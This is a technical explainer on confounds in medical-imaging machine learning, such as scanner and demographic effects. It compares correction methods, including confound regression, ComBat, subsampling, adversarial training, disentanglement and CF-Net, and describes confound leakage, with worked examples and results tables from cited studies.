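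x = α + βy + γ_s + δ_s ε

where α is the overall average, β the effect of the diagnosis, γ_s the site's shift, δ_s its spread and ε the remaining variation. The corrected value is

x_corr = α̂ + β̂y + (x − α̂ − β̂y − γ̂_s) / δ̂_s

A small site gives unreliable estimates of γ and δ for any single feature, so ComBat pulls them towards that site's average across all features.

In the two-scanner example, ComBat would estimate the scanner's shift correctly as 2, because its model includes the diagnosis. If a researcher left the diagnosis out, the estimate would be 2.6, as in ordinary confound regression. ComBat would also remove the difference in spread listed above, but not the interaction, because it treats each feature separately.

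Including the diagnosis is impractical for new patients, whose diagnosis is not yet known. It can also bias the evaluation. If researchers harmonise the whole dataset before splitting it, the test participants' labels influence their corrected features. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier statistical work in which combining the removal of site or batch effects with a comparison of groups exaggerated the differences between them.

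If no participant visited more than one site, the shift γ_s mixes the effect of the equipment (*measurement bias*) with the effect of recruiting different people at each site (*sampling bias*). Researchers can add age or sex to the model to preserve their effects, but the adjustment removes any unrecorded difference between the sites' participants, such as severity of illness, along with the scanner effect. Recording the same people at several sites avoids this problem.

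### Dropping participants until the correlation is gone

Researchers can also leave the features unchanged and discard participants until the confound no longer correlates with the label. In the two-scanner example, they would keep 100 people from each of the four groups and discard the other 600. When each scanner and each diagnosis makes up half the sample, the share of participants that remains is 1 − |φ|, where φ is the correlation between scanner and diagnosis. At φ = 0.9, only 100 of the 1,000 people would remain.

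Snoek and colleagues removed the correlation between gender and brain size by dropping 100 of the 217 participants from the grey-matter data and 86 from the white-matter data. The classifier's performance often stayed the same or rose, especially for grey matter. It should have fallen, because the sample was much smaller and the classifier could no longer use brain size.

Snoek and colleagues attribute this to which participants were dropped. The classifier did worse on the discarded participants than on the remaining ones, so dropping them made the test easier. In a simulation with one feature and 1,000 people, subsampling raised accuracy from 59% to 80%. The classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded people and 20% of those who remained. The researchers chose this dataset because it was the most extreme of 1,000, so it shows how the effect arises but not its typical size. In another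 simulation, subsampling did better than the uncorrected model only when the features contained real signal and relatively little of the confound.

Whether the higher score counts as a bias depends on where the model will be used. If scanner and illness are unrelated at the hospital that will use the model, a balanced sample reasonably represents its patients. But there is no population in which men and women have brains of the same size on average, so we learn little about real men and women from a score on a sample balanced for brain size. Balancing also does not always raise the score. When Badgeley and colleagues matched their hip X-rays on patient traits and hospital details, the AUC fell to chance.

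Losing data can be a more serious problem than the bias. In the study of adolescent drinking, dropping participants to balance sex and site removed roughly 100 to 250 people from the training data, and the prediction of alcohol misuse was no longer significant. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample. They preferred to repeat participants from the underrepresented groups, in the training data only, and the prediction then stayed significant. This supports their explanation, because repetition also removes the correlation but keeps everyone in the training set. Other methods use the same idea to rebalance the data while a network trains.

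### How a correction can add the confound to the data

Hamdan and colleagues found that confound regression can add information about the confound to features that had contained almost none, even when researchers fit the regression correctly within each training fold. They call this *confound leakage*.

A yes-or-no feature, coded as 1 and 0, can be almost useless for identifying the scanner. For example, 52% of people on scanner A might have a 1 in the training data, compared with 48% on scanner B. Regression then subtracts 0.52 from the feature's value for everyone on scanner A and 0.48 for everyone on scanner B.

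| Original value | Corrected, scanner A | Corrected, scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0 | −0.52 | −0.48 |

The correction turns the feature's two values, which each occurred on both scanners, into four values that each occur on only one. A linear model can make little use of this, because the corrected feature is almost identical to the original. But a *decision tree*, which classifies by comparing values with thresholds such as 0.5, can identify the scanner perfectly with three thresholds. This also works for new people, because the correction uses the same two averages for them. The correction itself introduces the information about the scanner, because the average it subtracts depends on which scanner each person was scanned on.

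In a simulation of this kind, Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage when a feature was perfectly balanced between the classes. After they swapped only two values in each fold, the AUC was 1.00 with the correction and 0.52 without it.

Continuous features can leak too, if their distributions have an unusual shape. Suppose a feature is always close to 10 on scanner A, but on scanner B it is close to 0 for half the people and close to 10 for the other half. A value close to 10 could then come from either scanner. The averages are 10 and 5, so after regression the values are close to 0 on scanner A and close to −5 or 5 on scanner B. The averages now match, as intended, but the values no longer overlap, so a model can use them to tell the scanners apart. Hamdan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a public dataset of house prices.

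To see how common the problem is, they used the label itself as the confound in ten public datasets. This is the strongest confound possible, and removing it should leave a model with little or nothing to learn. Linear models got worse, but random forests improved in seven of the ten datasets, single decision trees in eight, and small neural networks in seven. They also tested artificial confounds whose correlation with the label was between 0.2 and 0.8, and saw signs of leakage in five datasets at one or more of these correlation strengths.

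An improvement after correction can also be genuine, because removing noise may uncover a real signal. To tell the difference, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the participants before the correction, which destroys any relation to the label. In data from a bank, a decision tree's AUC for predicting which customers would open a deposit account rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the label itself was "removed" as a confound. With shuffled features, the AUC was 0.48 without correction and 0.99 with it, so the gain must have come from the correction. However, in a simulation, the test missed leakage that depended on the feature having a different distribution in each confound group, because ordinary shuffling destroyed that difference.

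The same leak occurred with a realistic confound. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 measurements of the speech of 126 people. The AUC rose from 0.71 without correction to 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score. Correcting for the depression score alone gave an AUC of 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when the speech features were shuffled. Depression scores correlated with ADHD at 0.61 in this sample, so the model could do well by using the information about depression in the corrected features. Fitting the regression only on healthy people did not prevent the leak.

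Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, suspected leakage in their own results. They recorded 231 healthy German speakers and extracted 264 measures of features such as pitch, loudness and rhythm. After regressing sex, age and education out of the speech features, they used a random forest to predict 66 scores from tests of attention, memory and mental flexibility. The model predicted only two scores to a useful degree, the times for the two parts of the trail-making test, with R² (the share of the variation that a model explains) of 0.26 and 0.21. Both predictions were worse without the correction.

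They then shuffled the speech features 1,000 times while leaving the link between the confounds and the test scores intact. For the first part of the trail-making test, about 20% of the shuffled datasets did at least as well as the real one, so the result could have come from the confounds alone. For the second part, fewer than 2% did, which suggests that speech contributed something. The evidence for leakage is weaker than in the ADHD study, because the differences between corrected and uncorrected models were fairly small. Still, the original result would have been easy to explain, because speech melody and the trail-making test both draw on attention and working memory, and earlier studies had linked them. Kuhles and colleagues spell out this interpretation to show how convincing it would have been.

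A rise in accuracy after a correction is therefore a reason to suspect a leak. There could still be a leak if accuracy doesn't rise, because the leak may only partly make up for the information the correction removed.

### Adjusting the predictions instead

Dinga and colleagues propose leaving the features alone and controlling for the confound after the model has made its predictions. The idea is to split the model's performance into a part that the confound can explain and a part that it cannot. A simple version compares two regressions on the test data, where ŷ is the model's prediction and c the confound:

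ΔR² = R²(y from c and ŷ) − R²(y from c)

If a model has learned only to recognise the scanner, its predictions explain no variation in the label beyond what the scanner already explains, so ΔR² is 0. This holds whether the model recognised the scanner from averages, spread or interactions, because any such trace affects the comparison only through ŷ. If a confound has a curved effect, as age can, the regressions need to allow for the curve, which the method of Dinga and colleagues can do.

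*How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* pursues the same goal through the choice of test set. For a confound such as site, it recommends testing on sites that were not in the training data. For a continuous confound such as age, it repeatedly removes participants, four at a time, favouring those who contribute most to the association between age and label, until the two are nearly independent in the remaining group. That group becomes the test set, and the removed participants become the training set.

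Neither method fixes the model, so a network that relies on the scanner will still rely on it for the next patient. The adjusted score only helps developers judge how much to trust the network. ΔR² can also underestimate how well the data can predict illness, because a model that relies on the scanner may not have learned signs of illness that another model could have.

### Grip strength: confound removed or signal lost?

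In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure the brain's contribution to strength, using brain scans and grip-strength measurements from more than 1,000 healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project. There is good reason to expect such a contribution, since people who begin strength training often get stronger before their muscles grow. The team trained linear models on 970 people and tested them on 75 others who were unrelated to one another. They then repeated the analysis after subtracting each sex's average from both the brain features and the strength scores.

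| Type of scan | R² before correction | R² after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | 0.369 | −0.038 |
| White matter | 0.342 | 0.013 |
| Brain at rest | 0.452 | 0.073 |
| Left-hand movement | 0.137 | 0.015 |
| Right-hand movement | 0.108 | −0.037 |
| All combined | 0.536 | 0.075 |

The men in the test set scored 126 on average and the women 109, with little overlap. Given these averages and the spread within each sex, sex alone would explain about 67% of the variation in strength. The combined model, which used five sets of brain measurements, explained only 54%.

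The two columns of the table are not quite comparable, because correction also removes the average difference in strength between men and women. Only the differences among men and among women remain, about a third of the original variation, so R² would fall somewhat even if the scans measured strength itself. If the combined model had estimated strength with random errors unrelated to sex, R² would have fallen from 0.54 to about 0.27. It fell to 0.075, and the results for the individual scans also fell further than the same calculation would predict. With 75 test participants the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the original accuracy came from recognising sex.

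Weber and colleagues also reversed the analysis. Their combined model identified a person's sex from the scans with 93% accuracy, which dropped to 69% after they corrected the brain features for strength. By the reasoning that made sex a confound for strength, strength would also be a confound for sex. Accuracy drops in both directions, which shows that the scans' information about sex and strength overlaps, but not which of the two the brain features reflect.

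For this reason, the correction does not prove that the brain contributes little to strength. If men's and women's brains differ in a way that affects how hard they can grip, that difference is part of the answer to the original question, and subtracting the average for each sex removed it along with the irrelevant differences. The study shows, more narrowly, that the uncorrected R² of 0.54 is not evidence of a brain signal for strength, and that these models could predict very little among people of the same sex. Weber and colleagues say only that the strength model was probably learning patterns associated with sex "at least in part".

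### When the confound and the label coincide

All of these methods depend on exceptions to the correlation, such as ill people scanned on scanner B, or weak men and strong women. There are no exceptions if every ill person was scanned on scanner A and every healthy person on scanner B. In some early COVID-19 datasets, the source of the data matched the diagnosis in the same way. The difference between the groups is then the sum of the illness effect and the scanner effect, and the two can't be separated. If the sum is 3, an illness effect of 1 and a scanner effect of 2 fit the data exactly as well as 0 and 3, or 3 and 0.

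When the scanner predicts the diagnosis without error, confound regression removes the whole difference between the diagnostic groups, since 1 − φ² is 0. ComBat has no unique solution if the diagnosis is included in its model and behaves like ordinary regression if it is not. Subsampling leaves no participants. ΔR² is 0 for every model, including one that recognises the illness perfectly, because no model can improve on the scanner's prediction. The most misleading outcome is that a non-linear model trained on the "corrected" data can appear almost perfect, as Hamdan and colleagues showed by using the label as the confound.

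The situation is only slightly better when illness and scanner almost coincide. At φ = 0.9, any estimate that separates the effect of illness from that of the scanner depends on the 50 exceptions among the 1,000 scans. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* adds that if the association is too strong, its procedure keeps selecting the same participants for the test set, so ten rounds of cross-validation amount to one.

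A gap in the data is less serious if all the ill people were scanned on scanner A but healthy people were scanned on both, because researchers can still fit the regression on the healthy people alone. But they would need to scan some ill people on scanner B to check whether the scanner affects ill people's images in the same way.

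## Can a network be trained to ignore a known confound?

Confound regression and ComBat adjust measurements already computed, such as the volumes of brain regions. A deep network learns its own features from the raw image as it trains, so there are no fixed measurements to adjust beforehand. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) therefore change the training itself in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*. Researchers can do this by giving some examples more weight, or by penalising the network for carrying information about the confound. Most of these methods need a record of the confound for the training examples.

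### Giving the exceptions more weight

*Rebalancing* means dropping or repeating examples, as in the study of adolescent drinking, or weighting them, until the confound no longer correlates with the label. If N scans fall into four groups, one for each combination of scanner and diagnosis, and group g contains n_g scans, the weight

w_g = N / (4n_g)

gives every group the same total influence. In the two-scanner example, each of the 800 scans that fit the scanner rule gets a weight of 0.625, and each of the 200 exceptions gets 2.5. Ill and healthy people then count equally on each scanner, so the scanner no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. Repeating each exception four times has the same effect.

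*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) uses the same groups but minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_(i in g) ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ(x_i) is its prediction for scan i, and ℓ is the loss on that scan. The table below compares three rules in the two-scanner example. One gives everyone a 50% chance of being ill, one uses only the scanner, and one uses signs of illness that are right for 80% of people in every group. The last two give their answers a probability of 80%.

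| Rule | Average loss | Average loss after rebalancing | Loss in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Scanner only | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.61 |
| Signs of illness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training minimises the first column, so nothing in it favours the signs of illness over the scanner. The scanner rule is worse than guessing under either of the other objectives.

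Both methods are weaker if the network memorises the exceptions, as networks often do. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, even though it still relies on the scanner to make predictions for new people. Memorising is easier when there are few exceptions. At φ = 0.9, rebalancing would use each of the 50 exceptions 19 times.

### Penalising traces of the confound

In *adversarial training*, part of the network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers z, its *representation*. One classifier predicts the label from z and another predicts the confound. With CE for the cross-entropy loss, the objective is

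L = CE(label) − λ CE(confound)

The encoder and the label classifier minimise L, while the confound classifier maximises it by predicting the confound as well as possible. The encoder can therefore reduce L by making the label easier to predict or the confound harder to predict, and λ sets the weight given to the confound.

In practice, a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the confound classifier does this in a single training step. It passes z forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the step that improves the classifier also changes the encoder so that z contains less of the information the classifier was using.

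*Disentanglement* keeps information about the confound but confines it to a separate part of the representation. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, split z into z₁, which predicts the label, and z₂, which predicts the confound. They train the network to minimise

L = ½[CE(label from z₁) + CE(confound from z₂)] + λD(z₁, z₂)

where D is a penalty meant to make the two parts independent. They tested three versions of D.

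*Distance correlation* compares every pair of images in a training batch. It is high if images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and 0 only if the two parts are independent. With dCov for the *distance covariance*, the root of the averaged products of the centred distances, it is

dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √[dCov(z₁, z₁) × dCov(z₂, z₂)]

*Mutual information neural estimation* (MINE) trains an additional network T to distinguish real pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same image, from shuffled pairs. The penalty is the largest value that T can reach for

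average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The better T can tell the pairs apart, the more information one part contains about the other. This method is slow because T needs further training after every change to the encoder.

The third penalty, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), measures whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If z₂ were an exact copy of z₁, their distributions would be identical and the penalty would be close to zero, even though each part could be determined exactly from the other.

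*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) alters the image before it reaches the classifier. It puts a small network, the "lens", in front of the classifier and trains it with reversed gradients to paint over whatever the classifier relies on. A penalty discourages the lens from changing more than a set share of the image. On photographs of geese and pelicans, adding a logo that gave away the class to the training images reduced accuracy on clean images from 79% to 52%, and the lens restored it to 74%. With a watermark across the whole image, the lens raised accuracy only from 52% to 61%. The lens can be trained without knowing the confound in advance, but the method assumes that the confound is small, which is not true of most traces of a scanner.

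Wang, Wu and Xing (2018), in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks Improves the Prediction*, edited a network after training. They retrained its top layer to predict the confound, then went back to the original network and zeroed the roughly 20–25% of weights that had changed most. Accuracy at recognising confused students from EEG rose from 73.3% to 75.0%. In their brain-tumour data, all the healthy scans came from one type of imaging and all the tumour scans from another. The test data had the same flaw, and higher accuracy on such a test set can't show that a network relies less on confounds.

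### When removing the confound removes the disease

Plain adversarial removal also penalises a network for using real signs of the label whenever the label and the confound are correlated in the training data. In the two-scanner example, 80% of ill people were scanned on scanner A, so a network that recognised the illness perfectly would be penalised because its predictions would help identify the scanner.

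If the representation contained no information at all about the scanner, the network would have to classify the same share of people as ill on both scanners. But 80% of the people on scanner A are ill, compared with 20% on scanner B. If the network classified half of each group as ill, at least 30% of its answers would be wrong, however clear the signs of illness were. In general, when each scanner and each diagnosis makes up half the sample, accuracy on the training data cannot exceed

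1 − |φ|/2

The accuracy limit is 70% at φ = 0.6 and 55% at φ = 0.9. The limit would disappear at a hospital where the scanner and the illness were unrelated, because a perfect detector's output would reveal nothing about the scanner. But the network learns from data in which the two are correlated, so the penalty can make it discard signs of illness that would have been useful at that hospital.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by training the confound predictor only on people with the same label. A perfect illness detector gives the same answer for every healthy person, so its answers within that group contain no information about the scanner. Any scanner information in the healthy people's representations must therefore come from something other than illness, and the penalty can remove it without removing the signs of illness. Formally, they aim to make the features F independent of the confound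 c given the label y, rather than independent of c altogether.

Their network, CF-Net, has the objective

min (encoder, label classifier) max (confound predictor) [L_label + λ corr²(c, ĉ)]

where L_label is the prediction loss for everyone and corr² is the squared correlation between the true and predicted confound in the chosen group. Using a correlation allows the method to handle continuous confounds such as age.

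In the first test, CF-Net had to recognise HIV infection from the brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy people. The patients were older on average (51 against 45). HIV also accelerates brain ageing, so the researchers trained the age predictor on healthy people only. On a subset matched for age, CF-Net had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 74.2%, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary network. CF-Net detected 63% of the younger patients, and the ordinary network detected 36%. When the researchers trained a new age predictor on the features each network had learned, the correlation between predicted and actual age was 0.95 for the ordinary network and 0.12 for CF-Net.

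The second test shows the drawback of plain removal more directly. The task was to distinguish boys from girls using brain scans of 674 adolescents. Pubertal development was the confound, because the girls were further along. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Everyone | Matched for puberty | Earlier puberty | Later puberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 90.6 |
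| Plain removal | 83.0 | 83.3 | 74.1 | 87.3 |
| Removal among girls only | 85.2 | 84.3 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| Removal among boys only | 88.8 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 93.0 |

Plain removal did worse than ordinary training even on the matched subset, where puberty didn't help to tell boys from girls, so it must have removed real differences between the sexes. Conditioning on boys largely avoided this and gave a significant improvement for children in earlier puberty. Conditioning on girls did not, probably because few girls had low puberty scores. The chosen group therefore has to cover the full range of the confound. The confound must also affect the other group in a similar way. Researchers make the same assumption when they fit a confound regression only on healthy people.

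A third test used hand X-rays of 12,611 children. The networks had to estimate bone age, and the confound was sex. Conditioning reduced the average error from 13.8 to 11.2 months, while removal without conditioning had about the same error as ordinary training. CF-Net had higher accuracy than other adversarial methods, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

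### Ten training methods on three datasets

Müller and Berens used three public collections to compare ordinary training, rebalancing, adversarial training and the three splitting methods. They also tested rebalancing combined with either adversarial training or one of the splitting methods.

- In Morpho-MNIST, networks had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the confound was whether the strokes were thin or thick.
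- In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, they had to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the confound was the patient's sex.
- In a collection of retinal scans, they had to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. The confound was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of detail, to imitate noise from the equipment.

The researchers selected the training images so that the label and the confound each split the sample roughly in half and agreed in 95% of cases, which gives a correlation (φ) of about 0.9. They tested every network on the collection's original test set, a balanced one (φ = 0), and one with the correlation reversed. Each cell gives the AUC on these three test sets in that order, averaged over five training runs.

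| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.99 / 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.88 |
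| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.74 / 0.49 | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.93 |

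When the correlation was reversed on the chest X-rays, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing alone raised the AUC to 0.84. Combining it with distance correlation gave 0.85, but that difference is far smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (0.04 to 0.05). The combination had a clear advantage only on the retinal scans, where it scored 0.98 in every run, while rebalancing alone averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09. So most of the improvement came from rebalancing, and the best evidence for adding disentanglement comes from an artificial confound.

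The researchers also varied the correlation in the training data and used the reversed test set to measure each method's gain over ordinary training. For the digits, no method helped much until the label and the confound agreed in more than 85% of cases (φ of about 0.7). At 95%, most methods gained 0.05 to 0.10 in AUC. At 98%, distance correlation and MMD gained only about 0.10 alone, but 0.25 to 0.30 with rebalancing. Rebalancing alone and MINE, with or without rebalancing, also gained 0.25 to 0.30.

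On the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% to 93% agreement and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. Rebalancing, MINE and distance correlation with rebalancing did best there, while adversarial training did about as well at 95% but not at 98%. On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped between 70% and 85% agreement, and adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%. These gains at lower agreement fit the pattern in the photoacoustic study, because a confound is more useful to a model when the signs of disease are weak. Effusion was the hardest of the three labels to recognise.

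#### What remained in the representation

Müller and Berens checked whether z₁ still contained the confound by predicting each test image's confound from its 30 nearest neighbours in z₁. They used the balanced test set, so chance accuracy is 50%. The last column gives the training time in minutes for digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans.

| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans | Minutes |
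|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 85% | 84% | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 67% | 80% | 1 / 2 / 6 |
| Adversarial | 59% | 69% | 76% | 10 / 19 / 11 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 55% | 61% | 65% | 3 / 8 / 12 |
| Distance correlation | 64% | 76% | 77% | 6 / 14 / 11 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 52% | 54% | 55% | 3 / 3 / 10 |
| MINE | 48% | 52% | 53% | 501 / 52 / 76 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 52% | 50% | 54% | 103 / 23 / 63 |
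| MMD | 72% | 82% | 88% | 11 / 5 / 9 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 98% | 60% | 96% | 1 / 1 / 7 |

The AUCs alone would not have shown these differences. After rebalancing, stroke thickness could still be read from the network's representation for 84% of the digit images, yet the network's AUC was 0.97 even with the correlation reversed. The final layer apparently made little use of the thickness information. A developer who reused the representation for another task could not count on that information being ignored again.

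MMD with rebalancing left the confound almost fully readable in two of the three datasets. Müller and Berens suggest that the penalty is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that the formula favors making z₁ and z₂ alike. On the retinal scans, both parts predicted the confound 96% of the time and the label 80% to 85% of the time, as would be expected if they held nearly the same information.

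The limit on plain removal probably explains why distance correlation needed rebalancing. At φ = 0.9, a z₁ that predicts the label well and a z₂ that predicts the confound well cannot be independent, so the penalty works against the classification. Rebalancing removes the correlation between the label and the confound, so the network can predict both well while keeping z₁ and z₂ independent. This does not explain why MINE did equally well without rebalancing. But MINE took about 8 to 167 times as long to train as distance correlation with rebalancing, which makes MINE the less practical choice.

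Each part of the representation had only two dimensions, and each dataset had one known confound. Müller and Berens did not include group DRO in the comparison or test the networks on images from a new hospital.

### Do demographic corrections hold at a new hospital?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, did test this. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training, resampling, group DRO, two adversarial methods and a general method for improving robustness. They then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The networks detected three conditions or classified an X-ray as having no finding, and the possible confounds were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined.

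For each disease, the researchers compared how often a network missed it in different groups. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the network missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap on the Boston test data with little loss of AUC. However, for the "no finding" label, networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in *calibration*, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

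Networks with equal error rates across demographic groups in Boston often did not have them elsewhere. Yang and colleagues checked, for 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait, whether the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. For effusion and age they did, with a correlation of 0.98. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5. A high overall AUC in Boston carried over much more reliably.

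A new gap in error rates between groups at another hospital does not prove that a network has gone back to using sex or race. One network trained on CheXpert wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy about equally often. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Differences in equipment or patients could affect the groups unequally even if the network did not use sex.

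Across 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and demographic trait, choosing the network whose features revealed least about the trait led to smaller external gaps, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Plain adversarial removal also had the smallest external gaps of the six methods. The study reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the advantage of adversarial removal over ordinary training, but 42 overlapping comparisons cannot support that much certainty. The value is probably so small because it reflects the 1,000 random resamples drawn from those comparisons.

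Demographic traits are often only weakly correlated with a diagnosis, so the success of plain removal here does not necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues' results. In the CheXpert data in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), the correlation between sex and an enlarged heart was weak even after the researchers had deleted half the images of women with the condition. It appeared in 8.1% of the women's training images and 15.9% of the men's, a φ of only about 0.1. When the correlation is that weak, removing the trait need not remove much of the diagnostic signal.

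That paper nonetheless argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. Its chest X-ray experiment used the same altered distribution for training and testing, so it does not show what happens at another hospital. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) tested a newer method on 34,809 CheXpert images. The method reduced the paper's measure of demographic structure in the representation by 59% compared with ordinary training, with a slight loss of AUC. If the pattern Yang and colleagues found is general, this result is promising for other hospitals, but the method would still need testing there.

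### Adding a few counterexamples

Researchers can also collect or make new exceptions. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested how many a network needs to unlearn a shortcut. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then continued training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of every car picture. To measure reliance on the square, they added it to 9,000 test pictures of other things. The predicted class changed for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% before the network trained on pictures with the square. The network also recognised only 48.3% of cars without the square.

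The correction used a small set of k pictures. About half showed other objects with the square added and their true labels kept, and the rest showed cars without the square. One control used the same pictures and labels but left the square off the other objects. A second control used randomly chosen pictures. All three versions also replayed 5,000 training pictures in each of five rounds to keep the network from losing what it had learned. The table shows how far sensitivity fell from 0.335.

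| Pictures in the set (k) | Counterexamples | Same pictures without the square | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 pictures, sensitivity fell to about 0.101 and the network recognised 80.5% of cars. Based on the controls, further training without the square on other objects accounted for 0.087 of the reduction. The remaining 0.146 (95% confidence interval 0.120 to 0.177) came from training with the square on objects that were not cars. Adding more counterexamples helped further, but adding more ordinary pictures did not.

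The correction was incomplete even with 200 pictures, which left sensitivity at around 0.06, about five times its original level. The same updates did no obvious harm to a network that had never learned the shortcut, and overall accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. The experiment covered only one artificial mark and five training runs, and the researchers knew exactly what to correct.

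### When a combination is missing

Rebalancing can only increase the influence of exceptions that are already in the data. If every ill person was scanned on scanner A and every healthy person on scanner B, there are no scans of ill people from scanner B to repeat or weight more heavily.

The other methods fail for related reasons. Group DRO has only two groups, and the scanner rule has almost no loss in either. Plain adversarial removal discards the diagnosis along with the scanner, which limits accuracy to 50%. Conditioning on the label does not help, because all the healthy people were scanned on the same machine and the confound predictor has nothing to learn. If researchers split the representation, both parts have to predict the same division of the data, so nothing determines which part should contain the illness and which the scanner.

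Zhang and colleagues show how such training can go wrong with real X-rays. They selected 275 training images from PadChest in which every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy person from back to front. A network trained on these images correctly classified 97.9% of validation images with the same pattern, but only 39.6% of 53 test images in which this pattern was reversed.

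If healthy people were scanned on both scanners but ill people only on scanner A, no weighting of the scans can remove the correlation while keeping both scanners and both diagnoses, because everyone on scanner B is healthy. Researchers could train on scanner A alone, or use Zhao and colleagues' method with the healthy people as the chosen group. Zhao and colleagues' method keeps all the data but, like a confound regression fitted only on healthy people, relies on an assumption that these data cannot test. They warn that when two groups have completely different values of the confound, no method is guaranteed to remove the bias using the data alone.

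Zhang and colleagues could make the missing pictures by adding a square to existing ones. But a scanner affects the whole image in ways that are only partly understood, so for most recording conditions someone has to record the missing combination.

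## What can recordings of the same participants under both conditions correct?

If a team scanned every ill person on one machine and every healthy person on another, it needs new recordings to separate the effects of the illness from those of the machine, but it does not have to repeat the study. It can scan a small group of volunteers on both machines and compare each volunteer's two recordings. A volunteer's age, sex and health are the same in both, so a consistent difference must come from the recording conditions. Recordings of the same people under two or more conditions are called *same-participant data*.

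### Subtracting the device effect

Suppose a clinic recorded all the patients in a study on device B, and a university recorded all the healthy controls on device A. Suppose also that some measurement averages 8 units higher in the patients. This gap is the sum of a disease effect and a device effect, and the study's own data are not enough to separate the two.

Sixteen volunteers are then recorded on both devices. Their values average 5 units higher on device B, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the average difference is 4/√16 = 1, so the device effect is 5 ± 1 and the disease effect is about 8 − 5 = 3.

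Paired recordings give a precise estimate of the device effect because each person's own level cancels out. If the measurement varies between people with a standard deviation of 10, comparing 16 people on device A with 16 other people on device B would estimate the effect with a standard error of 10 × √(2/16), or about 3.5.

The uncertainty about the device carries over to the disease effect. With SE for the standard error,

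SE(disease)² = SE(gap)² + SE(device)²

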